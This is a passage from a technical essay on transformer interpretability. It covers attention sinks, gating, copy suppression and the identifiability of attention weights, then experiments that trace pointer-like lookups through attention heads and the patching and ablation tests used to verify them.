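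However, when they trained with a simpler optimisation method, the very long states disappeared but the sinks remained. So a long state can contribute to a sink, but small models, at least, can form one without it.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are both shorter than those of other tokens, so a long hidden state does not produce a sink by making the key long. The first token's scores are high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key can still get the highest score if the other keys are at wide enough angles to the query. In this respect the first token acts as a constant added to one score for every query, unlike an address, which matches only some queries.

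### Removing sinks with a gate

If heads use sinks because they can't otherwise output nothing, then a switch on each head's output should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. After the head has computed its weighted sum, the model multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1, which it computes from the state at the reading position. In the simplest version there is one such number, $g_i$, for each head, so the contribution of position $j$ becomes

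$$g_i\, a_{ij} f_j .$$

In the language models compared, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. It also improved the models. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the most effective version lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, while adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads lowered it only to 5.953. The version with one number per head added only 1.6 million parameters and still lowered perplexity to 5.792. Sinks may therefore be a rather poor way for a head to do nothing, which models learn because ordinary softmax has no better way.

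Heatmaps from a gated model are not necessarily easier to read as pointers, though they look more informative without the bright column at the first token. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on "Paris" while its gate is at 0.01, and then the word contributes almost nothing. In an ordinary model, attention to the sink is a visible sign that the head is idle, but in a gated model that information is in $g_i$, which a heatmap of the weights doesn't show.

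### Sinks that do send something

Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that gets an exceptional amount of attention and has little content that matters to the task. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) define sinks by attention alone and find that they do two different things.

They call the first an adaptive no-op, which is the idle head again. They prove that if a head puts a share of at least $1-\epsilon$ on the sink and its output has a length of at most $\delta$, then the sink's value can't be longer than

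$$\frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. If 95% of the weight is on the sink, the output is no longer than 0.05 and the longest value is 1, then the sink's value is at most about 0.11. The head could not hide a large value at the sink by cancelling it with the other positions, because they have too little weight.

The second is a broadcast. The sink's value vector has a normal length, and since every position attends to the sink, every position receives nearly the same vector. A two-layer model learned to do this in a toy task that required adding one token's content to all the others. In a broadcast, the bright column in the heatmap does show where information comes from.

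Fesser and colleagues looked for both no-op and broadcast sinks in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. In DINOv2, a large model, most sinks in early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the normal length, while most in deeper layers had values of normal length. The researchers then measured how changing the sinks affected the model's final states. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly affected them, but giving it an ordinary value or removing the attention to it did. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution also affected them. These results confirm that the length of the value is a good way to distinguish the two kinds.

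Replacing a broadcast sink's value with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value. Much of what these sinks send may therefore be a fairly standard vector that the model needs everywhere, rather than information about the particular image.

Gates also affected the two kinds of sink differently in the vision models, eliminating no-op sinks but increasing the number of broadcast sinks. Qiu and colleagues reported no attention sink in their gated language models. The results may differ because a patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other patch, while a token in a language model cannot attend to later ones, so the first token has no other text to summarise. The vision results therefore don't establish that sinks in language models broadcast anything, but they do show that a bright column in an attention map is not enough to conclude that a head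 is idle.

### Attention that lowers a word's probability

A large weight and a long value vector together still leave open which way the contribution pushes the prediction. Let $u_w$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's score for the word $w$ as the next word. Leaving aside later layers, the head changes that score by

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(u_w \cdot f_j),$$

and the dot product can be negative. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on an earlier "Paris", and the dot product of its transformed value with the direction for "Paris" is −3. The score for "Paris" falls by 2.4. If the other scores stay the same and the probability of "Paris" was 80%, it drops to about 27%.

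*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that attends to an earlier token and lowers the probability that it comes next. This can be useful when other parts of a model assign too high a probability to a word just because it appeared before. An induction head that raises the probability of "Paris" and a copy-suppressing head that lowers it could have the same heatmap, with a bright square on "Paris". Measuring the lengths of contributions, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, would not distinguish them either, because lengths are never negative.

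Copy suppression is compatible with the pointer reading. The head selects a definite position and uses the identity of the word there, and moving its attention to "London" would lower the probability of "London" instead. All four conditions can hold. But the head looking up a word doesn't imply that the word supports the prediction, which is what people usually take a highlighted word to mean.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* tests this second claim. The 2022 paper counts an explanation as a violation if it gets the direction of an input's effect wrong, for example by marking a word as important support for a prediction when the word lowers the model's confidence. The study covered nine explanation methods, eight model architectures and six tasks, and found highly weighted inputs that reduced confidence. Raw attention weights can't flag these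 cases because they are all positive. A violation also doesn't show whether the head suppressed the word itself or passed on information that a later layer used against the prediction.

### Different weights, same output

So far we have taken the weights as given and asked what they deliver. One can also ask whether the output depends on having these weights and no others. Brunner and colleagues call the attention weights of a head identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. Often it doesn't. Take three positions with

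$$v_3 = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

If the third token's value vector is the average of the first two, the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the same weighted sum. Softmax can't produce exact zeros, but (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) also give that sum. Later layers receive only the sum, so their output can't depend on which of these weights produced it.

In a short text this requires a coincidence among the values. In a long text it is unavoidable. Two sets of weights $a$ and $b$ give the same output if

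$$\sum_j (a_j - b_j)\,v_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j (a_j - b_j) = 0,$$

where the second equation holds because both sets sum to 1. If each value vector has 128 entries, as in a typical model with 7 billion parameters, these are 129 equations in as many unknowns as there are positions. From 130 positions on, there are always infinitely many solutions. Since softmax weights are all positive, we can move at least a small distance along one of these solutions without making any weight negative.

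The 2019 searches for alternative weights had to be run separately for each text and allowed a small change in the prediction. Here, algebra guarantees that alternatives exist and that the output stays exactly the same, but not that the alternatives look very different. How far the weights can move before one of them reaches zero depends on the values, and in some texts the alternatives may all produce nearly the same heatmap.

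Brunner and colleagues warn that explanations based on unidentifiable weights may be unwarranted. They propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and reading the remainder, which they call effective attention. In the example with $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) turn into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The result is unique, but it's a poor guide to where the head attended, because it gives position 3 a third of the attention even when its original weight was zero. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) adds that effective attention generally isn't a probability distribution, and proposes a different correction that does produce one.

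*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis considers how a head combines values with given weights, but not how it computes those weights from its queries and keys. With fixed keys of 64 entries, a head can vary its scores only through the 64 numbers in its query, however many positions there are. Many of the alternative sets of weights that give the same output therefore cannot come from any query. The paper finds that identifiability depends strongly on the size of the keys.

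A simpler reply, which also applies to the 2019 searches, is that the model computed one particular set of weights, and those weights show which positions the head used, even if other weights would have given the same sum. Which set it computed matters because if we replace the value at position 3, a head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) returns the same output as before, while a head with weights (0, 0, 1) returns the new value.

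## Have attention heads that work as pointers been found in language models?

Researchers have found pointers in language models by changing a suspected pointer and checking that the model's answer changed accordingly. So far, they have traced most of these pointers to certain layers or groups of heads rather than to single heads.

Induction heads find the place where a word occurred before, but many questions about a text need another kind of lookup. If a text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, a model must connect Ann with pie, not jam, to work out what she loves. Researchers call this binding. As Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) recount in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models use internal tags to mark which items belong together, and named these tags binding IDs. In 2024, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui described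 ordering IDs, tags for the order in which items appear.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with an apple in box A, a banana in box B and cherries in box C, followed by a question about the colour of the fruit in box B. The model uses a tag for "second" to get from the second box to the second fruit. The tag doesn't depend on the words, so it would be the same if box B held a hammer.

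### Two lookups in a short story

Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes the cup contains.

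They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that answered about 95% of such questions correctly. They propose that it finds the drink in two steps, which they call lookbacks, each with an address, a pointer and a payload.

| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Address, stored at each drink | Order tags of the character and the object | Order tag of the drink |
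| Pointer, held at the last token | Order tags of the character and the object in the question | Order tag of the drink |
| Payload, fetched from the drink | Order tag of the drink | The drink itself |

For the question about Carla's cup, the pointer in the binding lookback stands for "second character, second object". This pointer matches the address at "coffee", where the payload is the tag for "second drink". The answer lookback then uses this tag as its pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

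In an induction head, only the earlier text needs a tag, because the query comes from the repeated word itself. In a lookback, copies of the same tag are stored both at the fact and at the place where the model needs that fact. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this because a model processes a story before it gets the question. Storing tags next to facts makes the facts easy to find, whatever the question is.

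The evidence for the two steps is that, in one experiment, the last token held the tag for many layers before it held the drink. A single lookup could have fetched the drink directly, since the drink and its tag are at the same position.

### The third drink

The experiment uses pairs of stories. Suppose the original is the story above, with the question about Carla's cup. The second story keeps the question but reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Without intervention, the model answers "coffee" for the original and "tea" for the second.

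Both prompts end with a colon, where the model produces its answer. Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the colon from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state contains.

| Content of the copied state | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |
| The answer from the second story | Tea |
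| A tag for Carla or her cup by name | Coffee |
| A tag for the first drink | Beer |

When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs.

Beer isn't the answer in either run, and it doesn't appear in the second story. The copied state must therefore have contained something that the later layers could use to find a drink in the original story, rather than the word itself. If the state had held a finished answer, the patch would have produced "tea" wherever it had any effect. The change from "beer" to "tea" suggests that the model fetches the drink between layers 52 and 56.

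This is a much better test than checking only whether the answer changes, because the pointer account predicts one particular answer and the copying account predicts a different one. Checking only for a change can mislead, as in the toy example with Ann and Bob.

The experiment can't distinguish a tag for "first drink" from a tag for a place in the text, because the stories follow templates and the first drink is always in about the same place. But Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiment on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, with two completely different stories in each pair. Patching layers 33 to 51 again redirected the model to the other candidate answer in the original story, in one case from "almond milk" to "oat milk". This makes a tag for a fixed place in the text unlikely, although they call their BigToM results preliminary.

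### Changing the address instead

To test the binding lookback separately, Prakash and colleagues used two stories with the same characters, objects and drinks, with only the order of the sentences reversed. The answer is "coffee" in both. They then replaced each drink's state in the original run with the same drink's state from the reversed run.

After this patch, "beer" is still the first drink in the text, but its state has the tags of a second drink that belongs to the second character and the second object. The question is still about Carla, the second character in the original story. If the model looks up her drink by its tags, it should now find "beer". It did, most reliably when the patch was applied at layers 33 to 38. Copying the words alone couldn't have this effect, since each drink keeps its own word.

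The patch shows that the information needed for the lookup is stored at the drink tokens. It doesn't show where in the state the address and the payload each are, because it replaces both together.

Prakash and colleagues also changed the tags at their source, by replacing the states of the characters and objects in the story with those from a story in reverse order. The answer mostly stayed the same when they let the rest of the run adjust, but it switched to the other drink when they froze the states of the drinks, so that the old addresses remained. This worked at layers 20 to 34. One would expect these results if the pointer and the address are copied from the same source, because changing both keeps them matched, while changing only the pointer makes it match the other drink's address.

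Prakash and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they added sentences like "Bob can observe Carla's actions". A patch that makes Bob able to see Carla should change the model's answer about what Bob believes is in her cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching only the sentence about who can see whom worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and everything after it worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places did. They explain this as a third lookback, in which changing only the address or only the pointer breaks the match. They couldn't establish what this lookback fetches, because with two characters several possibilities give the same answers.

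The other two models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, showed the same overall pattern. The Qwen model also used both lookups in stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, as long as the characters couldn't see each other.

### What happens in longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of items and found that lookup by position became unreliable in the middle of the list. A story with two drinks can't show this, because each drink is either the first or the last. They also describe two other ways models find the answer.

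In their test, they again copy the state at the last token from one run into another. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves, so the answer is "pie". After the patch, each kind of pointer leads to a different answer in the original text.

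| Mechanism | What the pointer identifies | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| No effect | – | Tea |

The lexical mechanism is the most intuitive one. The question contains "Ann", so the model looks for the item that belongs to Ann.

That can't work for a question like "Who loves tea?", because attention in a language model only goes backwards. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so no head can store "tea" as an address at "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model instead stores a tag for "Tim" at "tea". At the word "tea" in the question, the model fetches this tag from the earlier "tea", and at the last token it uses the tag to find "Tim". They call this mechanism reflexive because the tag comes from the word it later points to.

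A reflexive pointer is hard to distinguish from a copied answer, since both lead to "pie" in the example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which isn't in the original text. A patch that copied the answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to match in the original text. Patching at the last layer before the model fetches the answer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The later result also shows that the model can output a word that isn't in the text, so the earlier patch failed to produce "cod" for some other reason.

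### How much does position explain?

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last groups. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the one the positional tag identified, so the tag still gave an approximate position.

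The other mechanisms made up for this. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, relied on the reflexive one when the answer came first, and used both when the answer was in the middle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three into a formula for the score of the answer from group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\} .$$

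Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers identify. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group by an amount that depends on the group's position. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ also depends on position. They fitted the weights and the width to the results of many patches, then tested how well the formula predicted Gemma's answer probabilities for combinations of groups they had left out of the fit. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

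| Formula | Similarity to the model's answers |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Position explains more than the paper's main comparison, 0.95 against 0.44, suggests, since a blurred position alone gets 0.76. An exact position does worse than treating all groups alike because it gives every other group a probability of zero, which lowers its score sharply whenever the model answers with a neighbouring group.

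The experiments also make the mechanisms point to different answers. In an ordinary prompt, the position, the name and the reflexive tag all lead to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the positional pointer to the same group as one of the others, the model consistently chose that group. Combining the mechanisms may therefore make lookups more reliable, because one can compensate when another is imprecise.

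They also put irrelevant sentences between the groups. The pattern remained largely intact at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of these sentences, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the positional tags for the first half of the list had almost disappeared, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

All nine models tested, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, behaved similarly on two tasks. Only two of the models were tested on all ten tasks, so the evidence doesn't cover every combination of model and task.

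The results are compatible with those from the stories. With only two drinks, the stories had no middle positions where information about position could blur. In the decisive experiment, the lexical mechanism would have led to "coffee", because the question about Carla was the same in both runs. A reflexive pointer to "tea" would have had no match in the original story. The answer "beer" therefore shows that position outweighed the name in those stories, but the experiment could not have detected a reflexive pointer.

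### More than one address

In a program, a pointer contains one address. The studies of language models suggest that a position can have several addresses, and that the model combines the matches. For example, "ale" might be both the item in the first group and the item that belongs to Ann. If a head attended strongly to "ale", the heatmap would look the same whichever address had produced the match. We would need to change the addresses separately to find out which one had.

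An address can also have several parts, and the one at "coffee" combines a tag for the character with a tag for the object. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) reports a similar structure in texts that state several facts about each person. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second kind of fact, like a cell in the second row and second column of a table.

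They looked for directions in the states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that encode these two numbers, and could read both from two to five dimensions in a middle layer. Then they moved the state of "Berlin" through different cells and asked the model to complete the analogy "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the state was in the cell for the second person and the second kind of fact, and fell gradually as the state moved away.

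Dai and colleagues also changed the question's side of the match by shifting the number for the kind of fact in the state of the example answer, "Perm". This lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer that the new number should select. Because they changed both sides of the lookup, their evidence is better than if they had only read the numbers from the states. But the boundaries of the cells aren't sharp, and the experiments don't identify which heads compare the question with the cells.

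Blurred tags make it harder to say that an attention weight points to a definite position. A positional tag for the middle of a long list behaves somewhat like the table-lookup head with a small gap, which puts some of its weight on neighbouring positions. The comparison is loose, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured answers, not attention weights. The lexical and reflexive tags are much more precise, since each favours a single group.

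### Separating the request from the pointer

The clearest evidence about particular heads comes from a model that processes images as well as text. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, whose language part has 36 layers of 32 heads. Each image is a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a different shape, and the model is asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model turns the image into a sequence of positions, so its heads can attend to parts of the picture as they do to words.

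They copied activations from one run, the source, into another, the target. The two runs have different letters and different orders of shapes, and they ask about different shapes. For example, with invented letters:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star | A |
| Source | circle, W | square, X | heart, Y | star, Z | heart | Y |

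If a patch carries over the request for a heart, the target's answer should be B, the letter in its own heart. If it carries over the result of the source's search, panel 3, the answer should be C. If it carries over the arrangement of shapes, the search for the target's star should lead to panel 4, where the source has a star, and the answer should be D. If it copies the source's answer, the answer should be Y.

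Gandikota and colleagues first copied the whole state at the colon where the model answers, and the result resembled the one with the drinks. Patches up to layer 20 did almost nothing, patches at layers 23 to 29 tended to produce the letter at the source's panel, and patches from layer 30 on copied the source's letter. So the state at the colon encodes a location before it encodes a letter.

They then patched the queries and keys of individual groups of heads at the word for the shape, which appears earlier in the prompt. They used different image pairs to select the heads than they used in the final tests.

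| What they patched at the word for the shape | Predicted answer in the example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | B, the target's heart | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | D, the source's star panel | 83.1% |
| Both, in 10 heads altogether | C, the source's heart panel | 95.0% |
| Outputs of 16 heads | C, the source's heart panel | 85.9% |

Using only the source's queries changed the answer but mostly didn't move the pointer. The queries specified a heart, so the heads attended to the heart in the target's own image. They attended to the source's panel only when they also used the source's keys. Intervening on the same number of random heads almost never had any of these effects.

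These heads fetch a location rather than a letter. When they read the source's image values but kept their own queries and keys, the answer stayed the same in over 95% of cases. As with the drinks, the result of one lookup becomes the pointer for the next. Sixteen other heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the location to the colon, where 32 heads use it to read the image.

The researchers call these 32 heads gaze heads and tested their two pathways separately. When they replaced the heads' queries with those of the source, the target answered with the letter at the source's panel in 74.0% of cases. When they instead let the heads read the source's image values, the target answered with the source's letter at the target's own panel, W in the example, in 93.7% of cases. So the query-key pathway selects the panel, and the value-output pathway supplies the letter. As a group, these heads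 come close to meeting all four conditions for a pointer.

An earlier study had selected gaze heads by where they attended as a model described comic panels. Of the 32 heads that Gandikota and colleagues chose by their effects, 23 were among the top 100 in the earlier ranking. But patching the queries of all 100 moved the answer in only 64.2% of cases, and patching their image values worked in 50.0%, compared with 93.7% for the 32 heads. Attention patterns helped to find possible pointers, but were less reliable for choosing between heads. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since comic panels contain much more than letters.

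The model also keeps its place when several panels match. Gandikota and colleagues copied the state at a comma from a run that had already listed the letters from panels 2 and 4. They patched it into a target run that had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and had listed nothing yet. With the patch at layer 20, the target went to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so the state recorded "done up to panel 4". If it had recorded that two letters were done, the target should have skipped two hearts and gone to panel 3, and if it had recorded which panels were done, the target should have started with panel 1. The state is also a pointer, but it marks where to continue from, and the model still has to find the next heart.

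### Groups of heads with backups

A group of heads can be enough to move a pointer even if the model doesn't rely on them alone to find the answer. When Gandikota and colleagues prevented 18 heads from attending to the image at the word for the shape, including all 16 whose outputs carried the pointer, the model still answered correctly in 84.9% of cases. Blocking every head at that word lowered accuracy to 40.4%. Other heads and other words in the prompt evidently contribute to the search.

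With the 32 gaze heads blocked from the image at the colon, the model still got 88.2% of answers right. It had already read the letter from the image while processing the words between the shape and the colon, and the researchers found no other heads at the colon that had taken over. Blocking the route through those earlier words as well left only 2.6% of answers correct. The 16 heads that carry the location to the colon are harder to replace, since blocking them from the text left only 7.8% of answers correct.

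None of these results shows that one head does one lookup. The vision-language study found its effects in groups of 8 to 32 heads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the entire state at the last token, and Dai and colleagues changed a few directions within a layer. Prakash and colleagues also narrowed the tags to a limited set of directions in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then compared those directions with each head's query and value matrices to connect them with heads. Heads in later layers fitted best, but they didn't patch those heads one at a time, so the fit only suggests which ones perform the lookup.

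A single head may often be the wrong unit to look for. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B used their attention on passages from four novels, excluding attention sinks. Almost every head performed a mixture of operations, and in the median head the most common one accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. A head that follows a pointer in a short story about drinks may therefore do something else on most text.

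### Stories made for the experiment

Most of the tests use templates because they need pairs of texts that differ in exactly one respect. Natural stories are hard to change so cleanly, so Prakash and colleagues couldn't repeat all their experiments on BigToM. In the experiments they could repeat, they found the same kinds of tags in similar layers, but the directions that encoded the tags were different. So even in one model, one can't use the directions found in the restaurant stories to read a pointer in another kind of text.

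Gandikota and colleagues had more success moving between tasks. The heads they found with shapes also worked, without a new search, when the question named a colour or an object. But when the panels contained three-letter words, the gaze heads mostly retrieved only the first letter.

The Prakash and Gandikota teams also tested only examples that the model answered correctly. This excludes few examples for their main models, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets about 95% of the basic stories right and the vision-language model gets about 99% of its questions right. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets only 35% of the same stories right, and the experiments don't show whether it lacks the tags, matches them badly, or retrieves the right drink but fails to use it.

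A small check in the vision-language study suggests that a model can attend to the right place and still misread what is there. When all 26 letters of the alphabet were in use, the model made few errors, and most of them were letters that weren't in the image, such as O for Q. In 97.6% of those errors, the gaze heads from the earlier study were attending to the correct panel.

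## Which tests can show that a head works as a pointer?

Redirecting a suspected pointer and checking whether the model gives the predicted answer tests only the last of the four conditions for a pointer. The other three need their own tests, and any of these tests can give a misleading result.

A model completes the invented prompt "Ann has the key, Bob has the map; Bob has the" with "map". The prompt has 13 positions, counting each word or punctuation mark as one token. Suppose a head at the last "the" puts 0.9 of its weight on "map". On the pointer reading, this head has looked up what Bob has.

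### A test for each condition

To see whether the weight falls on a definite position, one measures the gap between the score of "map" and the other scores, then lengthens the text. If every other position scores 4.7 below "map", adding sentences about the weather until there are 1,000 positions lowers the weight on "map" from 90% to 10%. A head that matches people to their objects should give such sentences much lower scores. Adding more people with objects, such as "Cara has the pen", is a harder test. If the head then spreads its weight evenly over all the objects, it finds objects but doesn't single out Bob's, which counts against its being a pointer.

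The position also has to store what the head supposedly fetches. We can train a decoder to identify Bob's object from the state at "map", but the model may never use what the decoder finds. Patching gives better evidence. We run a second prompt in which Bob has the pen, then copy the state at "pen" over the state at "map" in the first run, at the layer where the head reads it. The answer should change to "pen". If it stays "map", the model gets the word from somewhere else. Patching the semicolon instead would show whether the model stores a summary there, as some models do at commas.

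To test the value-output pathway, we multiply the weight on "map" by the transformed value at that position and measure how much the result raises the score of "map" over that of "key". If the weight is 0.9 and the transformed value favours "map" by 3, the contribution is 2.7, which multiplies the odds of "map" over "key" by about 15. A contribution near zero counts against a pointer to "map", however large the weight, but a negative contribution doesn't, because a copy-suppressing head also looks up a word. This calculation leaves out later layers, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, warn that such measurements get worse the further the head is from the output. For an earlier head, it is safer to replace the head's output and check the model's answer.

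To test the last condition, we need two more prompts:

- Run A: "Ann has the pen, Bob has the cup; Ann has the"
- Run B: "Bob has the pen, Ann has the cup; Ann has the"

We copy this head's queries, keys or values from one of these runs into the original run and leave everything else alone.

| Copied into the head | Answer if the head matches names | Result that counts against this |
|---|---|---|
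| Query at the last word, from run A | key | map |
| Keys at all positions, from run B | key | map |
| Query and keys, from run B | map | key |
| Values at all positions, from run A | cup | map |

The query from run A matches Ann's tag, so it should direct the head to "key". The keys from run B put Bob's tag at the first object, so the original query, which matches Bob's tag, should also direct the head to "key". If the query and keys both come from run B, they match again at the second object, which is "map" in the original run. Using the values from run A changes only the information the head retrieves.

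A head can be a pointer and still give an unexpected result. If the head matches people by order rather than by name, the keys from run B change nothing, because the second person's object is still the second object. If the values from run A change nothing, the head may be fetching a location for a later head to use, as some heads did in the vision-language model. But if the query from run A leaves the attention on "map", the head attends there whatever the question is, perhaps because "map" is the most recent object. Other heads may also supply the answer, so a test has to check this head's weights and output as well as the model's answer.

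### Removing, blocking and replacing

A common shortcut is to remove the attention to "map" and see whether the model still answers correctly. There are several ways to do this, and they test different things. Suppose "map" has a weight of 0.90, "key" has 0.05, and the other positions share the remaining 0.05. The value at "map" favours "map" over "key" by 3, the value at "key" favours "key" over "map" by 3, and the other values favour neither.

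| What we do | Weight on "map" | Weight on "key" | Push towards "map" over "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Set the weight on "map" to zero after softmax | 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Block "map" before softmax | 0 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Give all 13 positions equal weight | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Replace the value at "map" with one for "pen" | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

Setting the weight to zero after softmax removes what "map" contributed through this head and changes nothing else. Blocking the position before softmax makes each of the other weights ten times as large, as in the example of the deleted sink. The head then pushes the model quite strongly towards "key". If the model answers "key", this may be because the head has started fetching the wrong object, not because it has stopped fetching the right one.

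Giving every visible position an equal weight tests whether it matters that the head selects a position at all. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses this method. The weights still sum to 1, but they no longer depend on the text. Replacing the value is the best of these tests for a pointer, because we can predict a specific result. The head should now push towards "pen", while the other methods can only show that the output was disrupted.

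Replacing a whole activation raises a similar problem, because the same replacement can have opposite effects on two prompts. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement on one scale, where +1 is the activation's normal value, −1 is its value in a contrasting run, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. On the true statement, changing the neuron's value to 6 moves it to −1 on the scale, but zeroing it moves it to −4, far beyond either natural value. On the false statement, zeroing it moves it to +4, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it.

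### When other components compensate

Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might have explained the compensation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect when single heads were removed, and found it on ordinary text, not only on special tasks. It describes this self-repair as imperfect and noisy.

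McDougall and colleagues traced part of this compensation to copy suppression. In GPT-2 small, they removed three heads that copy the right name in sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Two later heads, which normally lower the probability of the name, accounted for 39% of the compensation. Suppose our head adds 2.7 to the score of "map", and a later head that suppresses likely words subtracts 1.0. Without our head, "map" is less likely, so the later head subtracts only 0.2. Removing our head therefore lowers the score by 1.9 instead of 2.7.

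Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components don't switch on when something breaks. They always oppose the signal, and removing the signal removes the opposition. To test this, they varied the strength of one or two neurons that carry much of the answer when a model judges statements true or false. If $\lambda$ is the position on their scale, they propose that a later component $r$ contributes

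$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda ,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is what it contributes when $\lambda$ is zero. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which pushes against the signal in proportion to its strength. A backup that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal was weak enough, then rise.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 components examined had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the effects fairly well at strengths left out of the fit. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern, all as counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. But the components were chosen because they had readable links to words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and other smooth curves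 might fit as well as a line.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that ordinary redundancy between heads has a similar effect. So if the model still answers "map" without our head, the head may still have been a pointer. Compensation matters less when we redirect the head. If its new query leads to "key" and the model answers "key", the test has succeeded despite any compensation.

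### Patches that take an unusual route

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason, especially if it changes only part of an activation. Researchers often want to find the particular directions in a vector that carry a piece of information, such as whose object the question is about. They can train a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. If $h$ is the activation in the original run, $h'$ is the one in the source run, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

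$$h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v .$$

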